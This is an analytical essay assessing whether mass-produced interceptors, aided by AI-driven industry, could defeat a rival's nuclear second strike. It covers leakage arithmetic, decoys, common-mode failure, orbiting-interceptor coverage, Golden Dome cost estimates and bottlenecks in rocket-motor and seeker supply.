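The extra defence isn't always expensive. In the January 1964 calculations, a defence against missiles alone was useless if the Soviet Union could send bombers to the same cities, but protecting those cities from bombers added only 5% to 10% to the cost. The September study put this at about 20%. Pimpale thinks ordinary air defences could stop most cruise missiles, and that sonar and torpedoes near major ports could stop Poseidon, whose performance nobody outside Russia has confirmed. He is probably right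 that a few exotic weapons would not decide the outcome, but a defender would still have to guard thousands of miles of coast and border against all these weapons at once, and the rival could choose where to attack.

### Do states actually respond?

US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected Soviet cities to have some kind of missile defence by the early 1970s, so he sped up the Poseidon submarine-launched missile and approved Minuteman missiles with three warheads each before he knew how large the Soviet system would be. According to Pimpale, the Soviet Union enlarged its arsenal and looked for ways around American defences. Russia's newer weapons fit the same pattern, since the Avangard glide vehicle, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo all make most sense as ways to get past interceptors.

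China is a less certain case. Its growing stockpile and new silo fields could be a response to American missile defence, but they could also be a response to more accurate American missiles or an attempt to catch up with the United States and Russia. Soviet behaviour in the 1960s suggests that the timing of a buildup is weak evidence of its motive. McNamara reported in 1966 that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles faster than forecast, before the United States had any defence for it to overcome.

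China's arsenal would double about every six years at the rate the Pentagon forecasts, far more slowly than the yearly doubling that some writers expect of automated industry. But China isn't building as fast as it could, and a government that believed its deterrent was about to fail would surely try to build faster.

### Answering without advanced AI

The cheapest responses also need the least AI. Loading stored warheads, digging silos and building more missiles of an existing design rely on old technology, and Pimpale accepts that a country without much AI could do them in bulk. Decoys are more doubtful. To fool a sensor, engineers have to know which signals it uses, and a defender with better AI could keep changing its software until existing decoys stopped working. New systems such as Burevestnik would be harder still, because they need the kind of engineering that AI would speed up for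 the other side.

In the long run, Pimpale expects the race to favour the leader. Earlier arms races ended in treaties because both sides found competing too expensive. If AI lowered one side's costs every year, that side would have less reason to stop, and its rival's new missiles would become more expensive relative to the interceptors that countered them. This would hurt Russia more than China, which has its own AI industry.

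A state that could no longer get a warhead through the leading country's defenses might threaten to explode nuclear bombs on its own territory and let the wind carry the fallout. Pimpale calls these doomsday weapons and notes that they need no missiles. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the state would mainly kill its own people. Pimpale estimates that deaths in the leading country would range from a few tens of thousands to millions. That country could prepare to sort food by contamination, keeping the cleanest for children and pregnant women, and to make some food from industrial chemicals. It could also try to destroy the bombs before they exploded. Pimpale therefore thinks the threat would weaken over time.

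Pimpale's inverted ratio also assumes that the rival's missiles never get cheaper. But the older, openly available AI models that he expects Russia to use could eventually automate the same engineering. If Russia made the same savings three years later, its missiles would get cheaper just as the interceptors had, and the ratio would return to its starting point unless the leader had cut its costs again. Pimpale allows three to five years to build the defences, so a three-year lag would barely cover construction.

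## Interceptors in mass: how many warheads would get through

Even if AI made interceptors much cheaper than missiles, a state relying on them would need to know how many warheads would get through. That number depends on how likely each interceptor is to hit and on whether interceptors tend to miss for the same reason.

### Three chances to stop a missile

A missile fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the chances of stopping it in its boost, midcourse and terminal phases.

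The boost phase is the first three to five minutes of flight, while the engines burn. The exhaust is bright enough for satellites to see, and the missile hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys. But the interceptor has to reach the missile before the engines stop. Interceptors launched from ships or drones might get close enough to North Korea to catch its slower missiles. Russian and Chinese silos are mostly far inland, so the interceptors would have to be stationed in orbit.

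Hitting a missile late may stop few of its warheads. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) describes a hit on a Soviet-designed SS-18 missile five seconds before it finishes releasing its ten warheads, when it has already released nine. An earlier hit can destroy the rocket but leave a warhead intact, which might then land on an ally.

In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defence time to fire more than once, and interceptors at a few sites can protect a whole country. However, without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon and release many empty ones beside it. The kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the target, detects all these objects only as points of light until a few seconds before impact. The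 attacker could also blind radars by exploding a warhead in space. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across.

The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute. Air resistance slows the light decoys and exposes the real warheads, but the interceptors have to be close to the target. The US Army's THAAD interceptors, which protect areas about the size of a military base from shorter-range missiles, can reach about 200 kilometres. Nobody has tested them against an intercontinental warhead. Mass production would help most obviously in this phase, because a state with enough interceptors could put batteries around every city.

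### Working out the leakage

Suppose the attacker launches *N* warheads and the defence fires *n* interceptors at each. The kill probability *p* is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, so the chance that it misses is 1 − *p*. If each miss is independent of the others, all *n* interceptors miss a particular warhead with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected leakage is therefore

*N*(1 − *p*)^*n*

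The chance of stopping a particular warhead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To stop them all, the defence has to succeed *N* times, which has a probability of

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*N*

The American system for intercepting intercontinental missiles has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, which suggests a kill probability of 0.55. The table applies that figure to an attack with 1,000 warheads, about as many as the Pentagon expects China to have by 2030.

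| Interceptors fired at each warhead | Total interceptors | Expected warheads getting through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | practically zero |
| 4 | 4,000 | 41 | practically zero |
| 6 | 6,000 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 9 | 9,000 | 0.8 | 47% |
| 12 | 12,000 | 0.07 | 93% |

With nine interceptors per warhead, fewer than one warhead would get through on average, but the defence would still be slightly more likely than not to lose at least one city. A 90% chance of stopping every warhead takes 12 interceptors for each.

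This arithmetic is the best argument for quantity. Each additional interceptor per warhead cuts the expected number of warheads that get through by more than half, so a state can make up for mediocre interceptors by building more of them. Better technology would reduce the number needed, since interceptors that hit 90% of the time would give the same 90% chance of stopping every warhead with four per warhead.

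A defence could also fire one interceptor, check whether it hit, and fire again only if it missed. With a kill probability of 0.55, this would use about 1.8 interceptors per warhead on average, so about 1,800 could replace 12,000. But there is time for only a few rounds, and each check has to be reliable. The American Physical Society says the United States has never tested this method with its current system, which doesn't appear to have sensors that can reliably confirm a kill.

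### What the tests show

The 55% figure comes from just 20 attempts, 11 of which were hits. That result would be fairly unsurprising if the true kill probability were anywhere from about a third to about three-quarters. At three-quarters, seven interceptors per warhead would give a 90% chance of stopping all 1,000 warheads. At one-third, even 12 per warhead would let about eight through.

The tests were also easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful one, the testers chose a time when the sun lit up the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and gave the interceptor that information in advance. The system has never been tested against several missiles at once. The physicists point out that a test costs $200 million to $300 million and that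 failures are embarrassing, so the Missile Defense Agency has little reason to make tests harder.

Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the agency disputed the study's first edition. The Pentagon's testing office takes a position between the agency's and the study's, saying the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

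Other interceptors have had some success. In 2020 an American ship destroyed a target of intercontinental range with an SM-3 IIA, a smaller and cheaper interceptor, under highly favourable conditions. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the short-range rockets it engages, and Israeli and American defences have stopped many Iranian ballistic missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that none of this shows that a national defence against nuclear missiles would work. The short-range rockets and Iranian missiles are slower than intercontinental missiles, and a defence that stopped 90% of the 1,000 nuclear warheads in the example would still let 100 through.

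### Decoys

If each of the 1,000 warheads travels with ten decoys that the defence can't tell apart from it, the defence has to fire at 11,000 objects. To keep the 93% chance of stopping every warhead, it needs 132,000 interceptors instead of 12,000. If it has only 12,000, it can fire two interceptors at 1,000 of the objects and one at each of the rest, and about 430 real warheads get through.

This problem is a matter of numbers, so a large enough industrial lead could solve it. A missile with four warheads and 40 decoys presents 44 objects, and firing 12 interceptors at each takes 528. Shulman and Aschenbrenner imagine thousands of interceptors per missile, which would be plenty. But balloons are light and cheap, so a rival could release 50 per warhead instead of ten, and the defence would then need more than four times as many interceptors.

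The quality of real decoys is uncertain. The American Physical Society notes that the techniques are well understood, and American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile states would probably have simple balloons and jammers by the time they tested long-range missiles. But an attacker can't easily test look-alike decoys in secret, so it might be less convinced than the defender that they would work.

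### Common-mode failure

The leakage formulas assume that each interceptor misses independently. Real interceptors share designs, software and sensors, so a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool all the others of the same type. This would be a common-mode failure, a fault or countermeasure that defeats every copy at once.

Let *c* be the probability of a common-mode failure. If it happens, all *N* warheads get through. If it doesn't, the earlier formula applies. The expected leakage becomes

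*cN* + (1 − *c*)*N*(1 − *p*)^*n*

Adding interceptors reduces the leakage from independent misses, but not the leakage from a common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats every interceptor. If the chance of such a failure is 5%, about 50 warheads in a 1,000-warhead attack would be expected to get through, whether the defence fires 12 interceptors or 1,000 at each one. Almost nothing would get through 19 times out of 20, and everything would get through the other time. The chance of stopping every warhead can therefore never rise above 95%, and a government would have to decide whether a one-in-20 chance of losing the country was acceptable.

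Nobody knows the value of *c*, but there are reasons to think it isn't tiny. The Missile Defense Agency has made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle on its long-range interceptors, which suggests design faults were part of the problem. The interceptors also depend on a small number of large radars. Testing can reveal design faults, but it can't easily reveal a weakness to a trick the rival has kept secret.

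Using different designs would help more than using extra copies. If a state built three kinds of interceptor, each with an independent 5% chance of common-mode failure, and enough of each kind to stop the whole attack by itself, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 times. The expected number of warheads getting through because of common-mode failure would fall from 50 to about 0.1. An industrial explosion could make this affordable, and AI engineers could produce more designs. But it would be difficult to make the failures independent. Three kinds of interceptor that took their targets from the same radar would all fail if the radar did, and if the same AI system designed all three, it might make the same mistake in each.

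Attacking a missile in different phases also makes interceptor failures somewhat more independent. A decoy balloon that fools a midcourse interceptor has no effect on an interceptor that hits the rocket before it releases the balloon.

### The absentee ratio

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends most of that time too far from any particular launch site to be useful. The absentee ratio is the number of orbiting interceptors a state needs for each one in position when a missile is launched.

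We can estimate it from geometry. Suppose the missile's engines burn for *T* seconds and the defence takes *t* seconds to detect the launch, confirm it and fire. An interceptor flying at speed *v* can then reach any missile within a distance *r* = *v*(*T* − *t*). If the interceptors are spread evenly between latitude *L* north and latitude *L* south, they cover an area of 4π*R*² sin *L*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. Each launch site has interceptors within reach over an area of about π*r*². Dividing the first area by the second gives

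absentee ratio = 4 sin *L* × (*R*/*r*)²

Stein and colleagues consider a hypothetical North Korean missile that burns for only 100 seconds. If the defence takes 30 seconds to respond and its interceptors fly at 4 kilometres a second, each can travel 280 kilometres before the missile burns out. At North Korea's latitude, the defence would then need about 1,400 interceptors per missile. Four such missiles would require about 5,600, consistent with Stein and colleagues' figure of more than 5,000.

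Because the reach is squared, small delays matter a lot. Defending against a missile that burned for 190 seconds, roughly the burn time Stein and colleagues estimate for the missiles in China's new silos, would take only about 270 interceptors. If a rival shortened the burn to 100 seconds, the defence would need five times as many. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn need be only 5% heavier than a normal one. Russia reportedly designed its Topol-M missile to burn faster than its predecessor to make it harder to intercept. But replacing a whole missile force takes many years, so a defender that built quickly might face mostly older missiles.

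The defence can also try to extend its reach by using faster interceptors or by launching them sooner. Faster interceptors need much more fuel, and one with a speed of 9.9 kilometres a second might weigh nearly 20 tons. Launching sooner adds no weight, and AI might help by speeding up the decision. Stein and colleagues include a case in which the defence responds within 15 seconds, but this leaves no real time for a person to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

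### Checking the 1,600 figure

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses a figure of more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to stop one Hwasong-18, which is the lower of two American Physical Society estimates. The defence needs at least 1,600 if it fires as soon as it has worked out the missile's path, and at least 3,600 if it allows 30 seconds for a decision. Both estimates assume that every interceptor works and that the defence does not try to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities in the contiguous United States.

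The simple formula gives only about 700 interceptors for the Hwasong-18, using the study's timings and allowing for the interceptors' acceleration. Most of the difference is probably because the formula puts one interceptor in reach on average, whereas the physicists wanted at least one in reach at every moment. An average of one would leave gaps that an attacker could wait for.

A third estimate is more favourable to the defence. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) includes a constellation of 7,800 interceptors that could engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time, or one missile for every 780 interceptors. Stein and colleagues suspect this estimate assumes a response within about 15 seconds.

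The table shows how many missiles Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could meet if the missiles all launched from the same area at about the same time.

| Source of the ratio | Orbiting interceptors per missile | Missiles 100,000 could meet, one shot each |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 780 | 128 |
| American Physical Society, no time to decide | 1,600 | 62 |
| American Physical Society, 30 seconds to decide | 3,600 | 27 |
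| Pimpale's own illustration | 10,000 | 10 |

"About the same time" means within roughly 200 seconds, because after that new interceptors orbit into place. Missiles launched from bases thousands of kilometres apart would also meet different interceptors, so the constellation could stop more than 62 of Russia's missiles in total. It would still have trouble stopping a full attack. The silo field at Hami, in western China, has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre.

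### Only the survivors

Pimpale agrees that defence against an intact arsenal is probably implausible, but the attacker in his scenario would have to stop only the missiles that survived its first strike. There might be a few dozen of these, fired from a submarine, some mobile launchers and any silos that launched in time. A mobile launcher carries only one missile, so it can't overwhelm the orbiting interceptors by itself. The most dangerous survivor would be a submarine that could fire its missiles one after another.

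He estimates that a submarine can launch about one missile a minute. At that rate, only three or four missiles would launch before the orbiting interceptors were replaced, and the constellation would easily intercept them. But in 1991 a Soviet submarine launched 16 missiles in under four minutes.

Suppose one Russian submarine survived a first strike and fired 16 missiles that quickly, each with four warheads and a burn as short as the Hwasong-18's. With a ratio of 1,600, Pimpale's constellation would have about 62 interceptors in reach, or nearly four per missile. If each interceptor had a 55% chance of success, an average of less than one missile, or about three warheads, would get through. If the defence took 30 seconds to decide, only 27 interceptors would be in reach, and an average of four or five missiles, with about 18 warheads, would get through.

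Ground-based interceptors would then have to stop the remaining 18 warheads. Firing seven at each would give a 93% chance of stopping them all. This would take 126 interceptors, or nearly 1,400 if each warhead has ten convincing decoys. The United States has 44 today, but a state with a large industrial lead could plausibly build 1,400.

Pimpale claims that improved ground-based interceptors alone could probably handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. By the leakage formula, a 90% chance of stopping them all would take 11 kill vehicles per warhead, or about 3,500 in total. The hundreds of rockets he imagines, each carrying tens of kill vehicles, would be enough. With ten decoys per warhead, however, the defence would need nearly 39,000 kill vehicles, so his claim depends heavily on whether it can recognise decoys.

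The defense also depends on the first strike working. Stopping two surviving submarines that fired from the same waters would take twice as many interceptors in orbit as stopping one. Pimpale notes that a rival might group its submarines for this reason, though this would make them easier to find. The rival would probably also know about the constellation in advance, since Pimpale accepts that a state can't hide it. It could attack the satellites as they went up, and a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. Pimpale replies that few anti-satellite weapons would survive a first strike, but the rival could use them before the strike if it were willing to attack satellites in peacetime.

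### What lasers would change

Lasers could help by destroying missiles or by identifying decoys. Their main advantage in destroying missiles is that light arrives almost instantly, so none of the boost phase is lost waiting for an interceptor to reach its target. A laser can also fire repeatedly. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that a three-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuelled missile 300 kilometres away in 5 to 20 seconds. One such laser could therefore destroy five to 20 missiles in a 100-second window, whereas an interceptor can destroy only one.

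Nobody has a usable laser of that strength. The US Navy is installing a 60-kilowatt laser that can destroy only fairly soft targets at short range, and Pimpale cites a 300-kilowatt one built in 2023. The physicists report widespread agreement that lasers able to disable intercontinental missiles will not be feasible within 15 years. AI research might make them feasible sooner, but a laser in orbit would also need enormous electrical power and a way to get rid of heat.

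Pimpale thinks identifying decoys is the more realistic job. A short pulse would vaporise a little of each object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push a light balloon noticeably off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. The defence could then fire only at the real warheads. In the 1,000-warhead example, this would cut the number of interceptors needed from 132,000 back to 12,000.

The identification would have to be extremely accurate. If the lasers misidentified 1% of the warheads as decoys, the defence would ignore ten warheads, which would get through however many interceptors it had left. A rival could also make its decoys heavier, though this would further reduce the number of warheads it could carry.

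### Golden Dome

The United States is the only country publicly planning a defence on anything like this scale. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a national system that would include interceptors in orbit. The idea resembles Brilliant Pebbles, a late-1980s plan for thousands of small orbiting interceptors. The Clinton administration cancelled that plan in 1993. Trump said he expected the system to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. He gave an initial price of $175 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

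General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, later raised the estimate to $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of that is for developing and buying the system, and the orbiting interceptors account for about 70% of this part. The Pentagon has published few details, so the office based its estimate on its own design, and the two figures may describe quite different systems.

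The estimate is a useful check on Pimpale's prices. About $700 billion for 7,800 interceptors is roughly $90 million for each place in the constellation. Stein and colleagues expect interceptors to fall out of orbit or fail after about five years, so that money would have to pay for about four interceptors per place, at some $22 million each. Pimpale's guess of $200,000 is about a hundredth of that.

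Much of the gap comes from launch prices. Pimpale assumes interceptors that weigh a tonne each and a future launch price of $100 per kilogram, which would put all 100,000 in orbit for $10 billion. SpaceX now charges about $4,200 per kilogram on its Falcon 9, so the same launches would cost $420 billion. Even at the $857 per kilogram that a launch may cost SpaceX itself, they would cost about $86 billion. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million as the lowest believable price for an interceptor, which would add $130 billion. About a fifth of the constellation would need replacing every year. Cheaper rockets and AI-designed interceptors could greatly reduce these figures, but both would have to succeed to reach Pimpale's total of $20 billion for 100,000 interceptors.

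The Pentagon isn't sure it will buy the orbiting interceptors. Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that their cost might keep them out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). The Pentagon has asked for $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 financial year. The next ground-based interceptors to join the existing 44 will be a new model that can carry several kill vehicles. The Pentagon plans to deploy 21 of them, starting in about 2028, at more than half a billion dollars each, including development and test models.

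## Rocket motors, explosives and seekers: what limits interceptor output

An interceptor can't be finished until its motor, seeker and many smaller parts have all arrived, so a state that wants thousands of interceptors has to expand many factories at once. The United States has built too few long-range interceptors to show how quickly this can happen, but three smaller types that American companies make every year provide better evidence. The PAC-3 MSE, the newest missile for the Army's Patriot batteries, defends bases and cities against shorter-range missiles. THAAD covers a wider area, and warships fire the SM-3 at missiles passing through space. An interceptor that could reliably stop intercontinental warheads would be harder to make than most of these, so their production record probably overstates how quickly its output could grow.

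### The parts and their makers

Much of an interceptor's weight is its solid rocket motor, a case filled with propellant. The propellant's main ingredient is ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen it needs to burn. Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles* (2026) cites an analysis by Govini, a defence software firm, that names American Pacific, in Utah, as the only American source of the chemical. Janes reports that a laboratory qualified Northrop Grumman in 2021, which might make it a second source. But each weapons programme approves its own suppliers, and Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Ammonium Perchlorate* (2024), a purchase notice, still described American Pacific as the only American manufacturer that met the Navy's requirements.

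Missile production needs only modest amounts of ammonium perchlorate. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports an estimate that replacing the munitions fired in the first 36 hours of the 2026 war with Iran would take about 124 tonnes, and each Space Shuttle launch burned several times as much. But one fire or explosion could stop nearly every American missile line. This almost happened in 1988, when an explosion destroyed the PEPCON plant in Nevada, one of two American producers. According to Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter, the country had two producers again within 17 months because the government guaranteed purchases. One of them left the market in 1998 after Cold War demand collapsed, leaving one.

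Motor production is nearly as concentrated. Govini counted six American manufacturers in 1995 and two in 2017, which are now parts of Northrop Grumman and L3Harris. L3Harris makes the motors for the PAC-3 MSE and THAAD. Several start-ups have entered the business, but the head of L3Harris argues that they will order nozzles, igniters and cases from the same few suppliers and "get to the back of the line". He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but Govini also found that the two established companies share a handful of suppliers. One of those suppliers was an explosives plant in Tennessee where a blast killed 16 people in October 2025.

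The interceptors destroy a warhead mainly by hitting it, so they need little or no explosive, but they need a very accurate seeker, the sensor that guides the missile in its last seconds. Boeing makes every PAC-3 MSE seeker at one site in Alabama. *Scaling Patriot Production* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) puts Boeing's 2025 output at 650 to 700 seekers. Lockheed Martin, which assembles and tests the missiles in Arkansas, delivered 620 that year.

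These numbers are close because yearly missile output can't exceed the smallest value of *s*/*a* for any part, where *s* is the number suppliers can deliver each year and *a* is the number each missile needs. Doubling the number of motors in 2025 would have produced almost no extra missiles, because there would have been no seekers for them. Boeing agreed in April 2026 to triple seeker production, and Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output* (2026) reports an October contract to do so.

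### What two wars used up

Iran launched around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in the 12-day war of June 2025. *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites reports that the United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s to help stop them. That was about a year and a half of THAAD production and twice the number of SM-3s that American forces expected to receive in 2025.

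The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran used far more interceptors. FPRI estimates that the coalition fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in five weeks. In the first four days it fired about 225 a day, while Lockheed was making 1.7 a day. A ceasefire reached in June soon collapsed. By late July, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026), the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, and 234 to 278 of its 452 prewar THAAD interceptors. Small Wars Journal gives the prewar Patriot stock as 2,330.

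The table combines these figures with the production targets in CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* and the recovery dates in CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

| | Recent output | Target | US use, June 2025 | US use, 2026 to late July | Stock back at prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 620 in 2025 | 2,000 a year by the end of 2030 | undisclosed | about 1,500 | mid-2029 or later |
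| THAAD | 96 a year | 400 a year | more than 150 | about 170 to 220 | end of 2029 |
| SM-3 | 39 due for US forces in 2025, 66 in 2026 | two to four times the existing rate | about 80 | uncertain, but relatively few | early 2029 |

Actual stock levels are secret, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the estimates. The Congressional Budget Office similarly found that the United States had probably lost between half and two-thirds of its interceptors since June 2025, according to a summary on the website of Defense Daily, which published *L3Harris Cuts Ribbon On New Rocket Motor Facility To Support GMLRS*. CSIS based its recovery dates on the first 39 days of fighting, so the later fighting has probably pushed them back.

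A nuclear exchange could be over within hours, too soon for factories to replace the interceptors used, so the leader would need its whole stock beforehand. A conventional war could use up that stock while a nuclear rival was watching. Allies also want a share. CSIS says about half of new PAC-3 MSEs go to other countries, and FPRI counts a foreign backlog of more than 4,300 Patriot rounds, about seven years of output at the 2025 rate.

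China and Russia don't publish interceptor production figures, so a direct comparison isn't possible. China can probably build new factories faster, since Denain and Rivière estimate that construction there takes six to nine months. But a country that can build a car plant quickly may still take years to make a good seeker.

### Why drones multiplied faster

Ukraine expanded drone production much faster than the United States expanded interceptor production. Charles Ferguson, a technology writer, estimates in his opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. He cites President Zelensky's expectation of ten million in 2026, which would take more than 20,000 a day. If Ukraine takes two years to reach ten million from the roughly 2 million that Denain and Rivière report, its output will have doubled about every ten months. Ferguson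 expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, though most Chinese drones are civilian.

Ukraine's workshops could start quickly because small drones use motors, batteries, cameras and chips that factories already make by the million for other customers, whereas PAC-3 seekers have no civilian use. Drone makers also hear from soldiers within days and change their designs within weeks, and a drone that fails costs its user a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Ferguson reports more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025. If production was close to the rates he gives, most of the drones hit nothing, yet the army still considered them a great success.

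The US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, at less than $10,000 each, to stop Iran's Shahed attack drones. A Shahed flies more slowly than a small passenger plane. But an intercontinental warhead arrives more than a hundred times faster than a Shahed, too fast for an interceptor drone to reach. So Ukraine's experience supports the parts of the mass-production argument that rely on cheap drones, such as searching for mobile launchers, much better than the parts that rely on millions of interceptors.

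The Pentagon is trying to close part of the gap with cheaper interceptors. CSIS describes an Army programme for interceptors costing less than $1 million and a Missile Defense Agency programme aiming for less than $750,000, compared with about $4 million for a PAC-3 MSE. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that only cheap weapons like these can be scaled up quickly enough to matter within two years, because the expensive ones were never designed for mass production.

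Cheaper interceptors could save money even if they missed more often, but they would require more rocket motors, which are already in short supply. Suppose a cheap model hits 20% of the time, compared with 55% for American long-range interceptors in tests. For a 90% chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads, a defender would have to fire about 41 cheap interceptors at each warhead instead of 12. The cheap model would save money if it cost less than about 30% as much, but the defender would need more than three times as many motors.

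### Money and demand

CSIS wrote after the 2026 campaign that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". That is fair for now, since the Army has awarded Lockheed a PAC-3 contract worth up to $58.6 billion. But earlier decisions not to buy caused some of today's delays, and CSIS traces the slow deliveries of most munitions to low funding in those years. THAAD deliveries to American forces stopped after July 2023 for a different reason. The American stock had apparently reached a certain level, so the factory turned to foreign orders, although the United States was still waiting in 2025 for 100 interceptors it had already bought. The price of one SM-3 model rose from about $9 million to nearly $24 million as the Pentagon proposed ending its production and then paid for extra missiles through emergency budgets.

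Small investments can remove some shortages. L3Harris told Breaking Defense that after it paid for new tooling, a motor-case maker raised monthly output by 1,000% and a nozzle maker raised capacity by 350%. The Pentagon has spent $9.3 million on the first American source of a fibre used in heat-resistant motor parts. In January 2026, Helicon, a small company hoping to become the second supplier of a common propellant binder, was waiting for a $15 million contract that a budget dispute had delayed.

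AI would not settle budget disputes. A government that believed interceptors would give it a decisive strategic advantage would probably find the money, though it would have to explain the purchase to its legislature and would alarm its rival. In August 2026, Doshi and colleagues found that more than 90% of a large fund for cheap weapons remained unspent, even though Congress had approved the money.

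### Skilled labour

Robots would help most with labour, but labour does not appear to be the tightest limit. Soha's *Mỹ gây sốc khi chi hàng chục tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese news report on the new contract, says Lockheed plans to expand its Arkansas workforce from 1,200 to about 1,850 while tripling PAC-3 capacity. Even if all of them worked on the PAC-3, output per worker would roughly double. Hiring 650 more workers is manageable for a large company.

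Robots could still raise output by working longer hours. The Pentagon's standard measure of economical production assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week. Running the same equipment around the clock would raise its weekly hours from 40 to 168, which could multiply output by up to 4.2, or about two doublings. CSIS notes that the PAC-3 line could in principle make 2,000 interceptors a year with its existing tools by adding shifts, if it had enough parts.

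Robots would also keep people away from explosives, so a state might accept more dangerous working conditions and expand faster. But the explosion in Tennessee would have destroyed the building even if only robots had worked there. A state would still need to space its plants out and have more than one of each.

### Certification

Before a missile maker can use a new supplier's part, it has to check that the part works as well as the old one, which is slow for propellant. An engineer at Nammo, a Norwegian motor maker, told Breaking Defense that replacing one powder with a supposedly identical one can mean developing the mixture again, then retesting the propellant, the motor and possibly the whole missile. Helicon expects qualifying its binder to take 18 months to two years once it has the money. *Slow Burn* (Hoffmann, 2026), a survey of Western motor makers, lists this kind of approval among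 the conditions for new companies to reduce dependence on the old ones.

Some of the checking is probably excessive. Military Times' *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts* (2026) reports that Castelion, an American start-up, buys chips made for cars at a tenth of the price of aerospace versions and gets them six times faster. No start-up had yet scaled up enough to replace an established supplier, so it is too early to say whether the cheaper parts are good enough.

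AI could shorten certification by predicting how a new mixture would behave, designing fewer and better tests, and writing the paperwork. Engineers would still have to fire real motors and find out whether they survive years of storage. A government in a hurry could skip these tests, but that would be unwise for nuclear defence, because a poorly tested propellant used in every interceptor could make the whole stock fail for the same reason.

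### Process time

FPRI gives a lead time of 24 months for a PAC-3 MSE and 30 months for its motor, and blames certification and the time propellant takes to cure, or harden. Curing normally takes days or weeks, so it can't account for most of the 30 months. Govini found that some nozzles take seven to ten months to arrive and energetic parts up to a year. According to CSIS, lead times also grow when orders exceed a company's capacity. Adding suppliers and using AI to coordinate them well might remove much of this waiting.

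A long lead time makes it harder to increase interceptor output quickly, but doesn't itself limit how many interceptors a factory can make. If each takes two years and the factory delivers 2,000 a year, about 4,000 will be in progress at once. If deliveries double every *D* months and each interceptor takes *L* months, the factory has to start 2^(*L*/*D*) interceptors for each one it finishes. With a lead time of 24 months, it would have to start four for every one delivered if deliveries doubled every year, and 256 if they doubled every three months. At the faster rate, the first large deliveries would depend on shortening the lead time.

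New plants also take time to build. Giangreco (2026) reports in *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production* that L3Harris began building two plants for PAC-3 motors in June 2026 and expects them to operate by 2027. Defense Daily's *Avio Breaks Ground On New Solid Rocket Motor Facility* describes a larger complex in Virginia that won't begin production until early 2029, more than two years after work started. Converting old factories is quicker, and Denain and Rivière found that American carmakers can refit a plant in six to ten months. The Pentagon has asked carmakers for help, and they could probably make cases and electronics, but nobody can safely fill rocket motors in an ordinary car plant.

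A motor factory can produce quickly once it is running. L3Harris says a new plant in Arkansas can make a motor for the GMLRS artillery rocket every nine minutes, or almost 14,000 a year on a single shift. These motors are simpler than an interceptor's, but the figure suggests that neither chemistry nor curing would limit interceptor motor output to hundreds a year if manufacturers had the orders, parts and approvals.

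### From a hundred a year to a hundred thousand

Planned growth in interceptor production is fairly slow. Lockheed Martin raised PAC-3 MSE production by more than 60% in two years (Lockheed Martin, 2026), a rate that doubles output about every three years. The largest interceptor contract in the programme's history requires an increase from 620 in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030, which is about the same rate of growth that Lockheed had already reached before the 2026 war.

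To see what different speeds would achieve, suppose a state makes *P* interceptors a year and doubles its output every *D* years. The time it needs to accumulate *N* interceptors is

*t* = *D* × log₂(1 + 0.69*N*/(*PD*))

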